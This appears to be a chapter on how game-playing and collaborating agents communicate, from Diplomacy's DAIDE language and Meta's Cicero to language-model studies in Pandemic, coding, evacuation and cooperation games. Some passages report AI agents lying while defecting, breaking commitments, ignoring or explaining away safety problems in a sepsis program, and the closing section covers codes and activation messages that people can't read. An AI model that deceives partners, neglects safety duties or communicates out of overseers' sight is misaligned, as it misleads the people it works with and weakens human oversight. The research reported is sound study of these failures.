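The first line is the condition that Russia does not build the fleet. If it holds, Turkey proposes (PRP) that both countries keep out of the Black Sea in spring 1902. Otherwise, Turkey insists (INS) on moving its own fleet there from Ankara. The branches follow the designers' advice to put after THN the outcome that the receiver would prefer.

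A program playing Russia could use the message when deciding what to build. It would simulate one future in which it builds no fleet and the Black Sea is empty, and another in which it builds a fleet and Turkey sends one, then compare its chances in each. After the winter turn, the server sends every player the list of builds, so both sides know which case applies.

This is a full conditional message, with a reusable "if" that works with any condition in the language. Each branch can contain another IFF, so a player can build chains like the Pandemic student's warning about Milan and Istanbul. The language also supports repair. A program that can't process a message replies HUH, marks the first word that caused the trouble, and lists the words it knows. Players can withdraw a proposal before everyone has accepted it.

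The language has no general word for "every". A player can name a list of provinces but can't refer to "every province with an enemy next to it", so a player who wants a rule to cover future cases can only list the provinces that qualify now. Players also can't name anything new. Level 8000 allows free text for everything else.

Programs have used only a small part of the language. In the project's early years, hardly any went above level 0, where players don't talk at all. Albert did, and *Coding Press* (2013), its programmer's notes, describes a peace agreement as the basic start to a relationship. The designers wrote the grammar for "if" in a few lines, but it is much harder to write a program that can decide when to send a conditional message and how to respond to one.

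### General-purpose agent languages

Other designers tried to write languages that agents could use for any task. The best-known are KQML, from the early 1990s, and FIPA-ACL, which followed later that decade. Both separate a message's purpose from its content. An agent labels its message as, for example, a question, a statement or a request, and writes the content in a second language the agents have agreed on. An agent playing Pandemic could label a message as a request and write "treat Bangkok" as the content.

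In FIPA-ACL, an agent can also send a "request-when" message to ask another agent to do something once a given statement becomes true, or a "request-whenever" message to ask it to do so every time the statement becomes true. The "if" is part of the general language, and only the event and the action are specific to the game. But the two agents still need shared words for the event and the action, which is most of the difficulty in a new game.

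FIPA-ACL defines its messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. For instance, an agent must believe a fact to inform another agent of it. The definition is clear, but an outside observer can't check whether the sender meets it without access to the sender's program.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol, launched in April 2025, avoids this problem by defining much less. It standardises how agents find each other, exchange messages and report the state of a task, such as "completed" or "input required". The agents have to work out what the text or data in a message means.

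### What added expressiveness costs

A richer language gives the sender more messages to consider. Suppose a player can choose from 100 simple proposals and 20 conditions. It can then form 20 × 100 × 100 = 200,000 "if, then, else" messages. If each branch can itself be one of those messages, there are about 800 billion. Kramár and colleagues faced a similar problem even without conditionals, because a turn of Diplomacy has at least 10²¹ legal actions. Their agents could examine only a sample of possible contracts.

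A sender can sometimes choose a message without searching through the alternatives. In Gnomes at Night, the agent plans first and then sends the part of the plan that concerns its partner, so choosing the message takes almost no extra computation. This works when the partner will probably cooperate. In Diplomacy, an agent also has to predict whether the other player will accept, which depends on what everyone else is offering.

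The receiver's work grows too, especially if it tries to infer why the sender chose a message, because it then has to compare that message with others the sender could have sent. This is manageable with nine flags, but with 200,000 conditionals the receiver would have to guess which alternatives the sender considered. If Ann mentions only what to do when red spreads, Ben can't tell whether she thinks blue is safe or hasn't thought about it.

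Each part added to a message is also another chance for error. When Chen, Fried and Topcu tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on conversations between people, it chose the right flag 74% of the time. An "if, then, else" message has three parts to interpret. If a model interpreted each part with 74% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get the whole message right about 41% of the time (0.74³). Current models would do much better, but they would still be more likely to make a mistake on a longer message.

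Mistakes like these had lasting effects in the first Gnomes at Night study, where the agent sometimes recorded walls that didn't exist. In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues therefore had the agent learn about walls only from the human's moves. That made its map more reliable, but a person could no longer tell the agent about a wall.

Players also check promises against moves. A contract for the next turn is easy to verify by comparing it with the other player's orders, and sanctioning depended on that. DAIDE's word for peace is harder to check because its designers defined it only vaguely. With a conditional promise, players see only the branch that applies, so if Russia never builds the fleet, nobody finds out whether Turkey would have sent its own.

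## Language models that talk to their partners

DAIDE's grammar included an "if", but hardly any programs used it. Language models can use "if" from their first game because they have learned to continue text from a vast amount of human writing. Two of them can send each other "if yellow spreads, fly to Lima" even though nobody has trained them on that sentence.

Designers can give instructions just as informally. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025), a paper about personality traits in language models, includes a prompt for a model playing the Scientist in Pandemic. The researchers asked it to plan moves with the other players, make suggestions and follow theirs, and pay attention to the latest suggestions because the board had changed. They didn't have to define a format for suggestions.

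When language models talk to their partners, vocabulary is no longer the main limit. A message helps only if it accurately describes what the speaker knows or plans, and the partner understands it and acts on it. The speaker also has to pick something worth saying, which *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) calls selection. The paper distinguishes selection from sufficiency (whether the format can carry the information the team needs) and utilization (whether the recipient uses the information correctly).

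Language models get a lot of common ground from human text. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue and a number, and a teammate guesses which words on the board it covers. In a game recorded in *MINDGAMES* (2026), the clue was "metal" for three words, and the teammate correctly chose "brass". Two agents in a referential game would have needed training to agree on what a clue like that meant.

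Knowing the words doesn't guarantee skill with hints, though. In Decrypto, a player hints at a secret code using keywords that her teammate also knows, while an opponent tries to work out the code. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that language models did worse at it than a non-representative group of non-experts. In Hanabi, too, models generally score lower than experienced people, who get about 18 to 23 points out of 25. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 models and found that those that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, while the others generally scored below 10.

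### How Cicero tied its messages to a plan

In 2022, researchers at Meta built Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how they trained its language model on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. A model that only imitated those messages would have produced plausible Diplomacy talk with no connection to its own next move. They therefore made each message depend on an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to:

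1. A planning program predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chooses Cicero's move.
2. From the moves the other player might plausibly make, it selects the one that is best for Cicero.
3. The language model writes a message that fits both moves. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, it might ask for that support.
4. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would be strategically poor.

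Cicero recalculated its intent whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version.

The human messages came without intents, so the researchers had to add them before training. They trained another model on conversations that seemed truthful and had it predict what both players would do if the conversation stopped at a given message. They used these predictions as the intents, rather than the moves players made afterwards, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. On a small test set, the predicted intents matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

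Experts then rated unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations.

| What the language model received | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither board nor plan | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| The board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| The board and the plan | 87% | 93% | 37% |

An intent is a list of moves and has no branches. Cicero could write the word "if", but the plan behind the message included moves for only one case. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents and concluded that they would be harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

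Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results don't show how much the messages contributed to its score.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much Cicero's messages help it. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. These three could write freely in some games and send only messages about moves in others, while in others their messages were replaced with random ones from old games. They did best with messages about moves, but gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with a gain of 2.8 from playing as France instead of Russia.

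Copies of one program can already predict each other fairly well, which makes them an odd test of communication. The researchers therefore also ran 24 games with people, and Cicero won 20 of them. The researchers asked the people to enter their planned moves before talking, and counted a suggestion as persuasive if the receiver changed plan and followed it.

| Sender and receiver | Suggestions that changed the receiver's plan |
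|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero seems to have been a more reliable partner than people were. An automatic check flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so these rates are rough. Yet people suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people.

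Tying messages to a plan made them more accurate, but it didn't get people to act on them. This may be partly because Diplomacy players, unlike Pandemic players, are rivals as well as allies. These players also knew that a program controlled some of their opponents, so they had reason to be wary of its suggestions.

### Games in which a few words are enough

Newer experiments compare language models that can send messages with models that can't. Communication helps a lot when the players mainly need to reassure each other. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) cites a Stag Hunt experiment in which a one-word channel raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. The original study, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), randomly assigned four models from different developers to the player roles. A single English word had an effect even though the models had no shared training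 in the game.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports a similar gain in a game where agents choose how much to contribute to their group. Average cooperation rose from 59% without messages to 92% with messages that everyone could read. Grok's cooperation rose from 4.5% to 95%.

With private messages only, the average was 70%, and Gemini cooperated less than it had without any messages (31.5% versus 55.5%). The researchers' view is that private messages allow side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while public ones create norms that the agents follow. Qwen reached only 62% even with full communication, and it sometimes lied while defecting.

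A message can also repair cooperation after it breaks down. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes two 30-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In the game without messages, each agent had concluded by round 20 that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In the game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in the next round and mostly continued to do so for the rest of the game. This is only one game of each kind, but it shows a use of language that the redundancy in learned codes can't replace.

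In the Stag Hunt, an agent gains nothing by defecting when its partner cooperates, so playing safe makes sense only if the partner might not cooperate. In the contribution game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent may gain by defecting when the others cooperate. In all three games, the useful message is short and is nearly always a proposal to cooperate, whereas a Pandemic team doesn't need to agree on whether to cooperate.

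### Work in which the details matter

Messages have helped much less when partners share a goal but have to fit detailed work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, and the two features affected overlapping code. The agents worked separately but could message each other in English at any time, and each message appeared in the other agent's next prompt. A pair succeeded only if their changes could be merged and both features then passed their tests.

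Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Allowing messages substantially reduced conflicting edits for all five models but didn't raise the success rate for any of them. This is probably because an agent can avoid a conflicting edit just by saying which lines it will change, but for the two features to work together, its partner also has to know what the new code will do.

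Khatua and colleagues found three kinds of failure:

- Poor messages. Agents left direct questions unanswered, sent information too late to affect a decision, or repeated status updates with no useful detail.
- Broken commitments. Agents agreed where their code would meet and then did something else, or made claims about their code that the partner couldn't verify.
- Wrong expectations. Agents duplicated work after a warning, or overwrote a partner's changes in the belief that the two versions would merge cleanly.

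The second kind also arose with contracts in Diplomacy. Players there could compare a promise with the moves that followed, but a coding agent working in its own copy of the software couldn't see whether its partner was keeping to the plan.

In the cooking game Overcooked, performance falls as the task requires more cooperation. In *Collab-Overcooked*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave two agents different ingredients and equipment and told only one of them how to make the dish, so the agents had to pass on instructions as well as food. GPT-4o succeeded 94% of the time at the easiest of six levels, 68% at the third and 4% at the hardest. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88% at the easiest level to 6% at the hardest. Agents that could handle a single request usually couldn't keep up a long series of them. Both models are old by now, so this pattern matters more than the levels at which they failed.

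Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much worse models do when a problem they can solve alone is split up. They gave one agent the whole problem, then gave two copies of that agent half each and let them talk for up to 50 exchanges. Across 32 tasks and 11 models, the loss in performance, or "tax", was smaller for more capable models. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success.

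Every model's performance suffered most on spatial tasks, where the agents had to agree on a frame of reference, such as which corner of a grid to count from. If one agent counts rows from the top and the other from the bottom, "row 2" is good English but still sends the partner to the wrong place.

Four faults were more common in failed conversations: an agent stated something that neither half of the problem contained, neither agent asked the other a specific question, neither combined the two halves before answering, or the partner accepted the answer without reworking it. Adding one instruction about each fault to the prompt closed a substantial part of the gap. The models could evidently avoid these faults more often than they did unprompted, which suggests poor conversational habits more than weak reasoning.

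### Facts that nobody mentions

Agents can also fail because none of them mentions the crucial fact. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with a method from social psychology. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people: West City across a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, or North Hill. All four know the same seven facts, which make North Hill look bad because a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two private facts rule out the tunnel in the same way.

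Nobody told the agents that they had different information. Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups.

People also find these tasks hard. On three of them, human groups improved from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after, and people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8% to 23.3%, and scored 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the score before discussion and the score with all the facts for people (26.0 / 47.9), and 31% for the model (22.5 / 72.5).

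To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how the agents talked in 18 of the tasks.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With an extra agent that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row resembles the ideal team that Pynadath and Tambe described, whose members report everything they observe. Once the facts had been reported, the models had little trouble combining them. In the structured exchange, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Before voting, it also had to state the best evidence and what remained uncertain. The agents could have done this in an ordinary discussion, but they tended to agree early on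 the option favoured by the facts they had in common.

More discussion didn't always help. On the first three tasks, GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20. Groups of three gained 35 percentage points from discussion, but groups of seven gained almost nothing.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models lost less performance when a problem was split in half between partners. Li and colleagues, however, found that neither size nor individual reasoning reliably predicted how well a model did in a group. The instructions may explain some of this difference, because agents in *The Collaboration Tax* knew that their partner had the other half of the problem and so had an obvious reason to ask. But the instructions can't explain all of it, because telling GPT-4.1 that agents held different information raised its score on the three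 tasks only to 36.7%.

### Group chat and responsibility

In a larger team, an agent may notice a problem and leave it to another agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

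No program could meet both the safety and cost goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even without unnecessary treatments, treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the experiment measured whether a team made the same choice as a single agent.

Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that teams caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. In the basic version, the programmers couldn't message anyone. A group chat among all nine agents partly helped with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Across all five models, the estimated gain was 12.5 points, which was not statistically significant. In a second task, a news recommender, the chat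 was unreliable.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it was missing cases, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. They could have described the problem to their teammates in the group chat.

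A more reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements, and to make one programmer responsible for checking the safety of the whole system and speaking up about problems, with permission to change anyone's code. Together, these changes raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 31.8 percentage points, with the same agents and language as before. These results come only from Claude models, on tasks designed to set safety against another goal.

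More messages can make a group perform worse. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes experiments with Mafia, a game in which most players try to identify a few hidden adversaries. Agents that all spoke at once did better than silent ones in all nine group compositions tested, with 8 to 46 players. Taking turns removed most of that advantage. With 70 players, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than agents that read none.

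### One chat with a person

People can talk to a language model without learning a code first, so researchers can now test whether talking helps people and models cooperate. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most played with GPT-5.2, knowing it was an AI, and the rest played with each other. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the cooperator earned none.

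Defecting always earns more points in a single round, so this is not a cooperative game in the sense used here. But after each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a player could expect four more on average. Defecting once gains a player 7 points, but if the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the player gets 13 fewer points in each later round, or about 52 fewer in all. Players who expect this response therefore do better by cooperating.

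| Partner and channel | How often people cooperated | Human chat contributions that stated an explicit rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | – |
| AI, one chat before each game | 84% | 20.9% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 3.1% |
| Person, chat before every round | About 77% | 3.0% |

One chat produced nearly all of the gain. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further chats added little because cooperation seldom needed restoring, since the AI almost always started by cooperating and rarely defected first. The difference between human and AI partners is less certain, because its statistical significance was borderline and people had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but 40 with each other.

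The last column helps show when conditional messages are worth sending. An explicit rule here is a plan for the repeated game, often a conditional one such as "I'll cooperate as long as you do". People stated such rules far more often when they couldn't speak again until the next game. This is what we'd expect from the earlier example with 64 plans, because people who could chat before every round could wait and see.

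Some of that drop occurred because someone who has stated a rule in round one needn't repeat it in round two. But the number of contributions with a rule also fell, from about 102 among the 72 people who had one chat per game (1.4 each) to about 26 among the 54 who could chat every round (0.5 each), as implied by the percentages. Even with a single chat, four in five contributions contained no explicit rule, and most people cooperated without one.

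The experiment also tested whether speakers carry out a threat when its condition comes true, which the Diplomacy examples couldn't. With chat before every round, speakers who had promised to cooperate if their partner did so kept their word 98% of the time. Speakers carried out only half of the 108 threats of punishment whose condition came true. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people keep promises and often bluff when they threaten, although these counts also include the AI's statements.

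A partner who hears only "if you defect, I'll defect" can't tell which half of the sentence contains the threat. Speakers in a cooperative game have no reason to bluff, but a plan can still fail if the speaker never worked out what she would do in the less likely case.

### Codes that people can't read

Agents that start with English may drift away from it. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that trained together did well at their task but developed language that people couldn't interpret. The reward depended on the partner's response, so nothing kept the agents using words in their usual senses. This was one reason Bakhtin and colleagues trained Cicero to stay close to human play. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small models to discuss suspects in the game Among Us without examples of human discussion.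 Agents on both sides made claims that the evidence didn't support, possibly because small models are poor at recalling details.

A code can also become private while every word remains English. Suppose two agents agree on a 30-word plan for an outbreak in Asia and from then on call it "plan B". They save 28 words each time, but an observer who missed the first message can't tell what "plan B" means. Shortened text is also hard for an observer to follow when it leaves out what both partners already know. People do this too. In the human pairs that Anwar and Georgalos studied, the median chat contribution was two words long.

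A written record of such agreements would help a newcomer, but it doesn't ensure that the agreements are good. In the Mafia experiments, groups that carried sixty generations of their own strategy notes did worse than groups with no notes.

Models can also communicate without words. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), researchers passed some of one model's activations to another, where they replaced the receiver's own. In one test, a signalling game, the sender read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Eiffel Tower", and the receiver had to say which country Alice was in.

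Passing activations recovered almost all of the difference between sending nothing and using a single model that saw both prompts. It beat sending a message in English in both games tested, and it used far less computation because the sender didn't have to write anything.

English was still expressive enough for the task, since the sender could have copied its sentence word for word and given the receiver the same facts as the single model. English did worse because the sender had to decide what to write, and didn't always write what the receiver needed. Sending activations avoids much of that choice by passing on the sender's internal representation of the text, similar to how the autoencoder agents broadcast a compressed version of what they saw.

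The method has limits as a common language. In these tests, both agents were copies of the same model, so the receiver's layers could use the sender's numbers directly. A model with a different design might not be able to use them, which would bring back the problem of playing with strangers. The method also requires access to the internals of both networks.

A person can't read the numbers. An experimenter could still replace them and see how the receiver's answer changed, as Lowe and colleagues did with learned symbols. But a human teammate in the middle of a game would have no readable message to question, and couldn't notice that the plan for Bangkok was based on a mistake about the rules.
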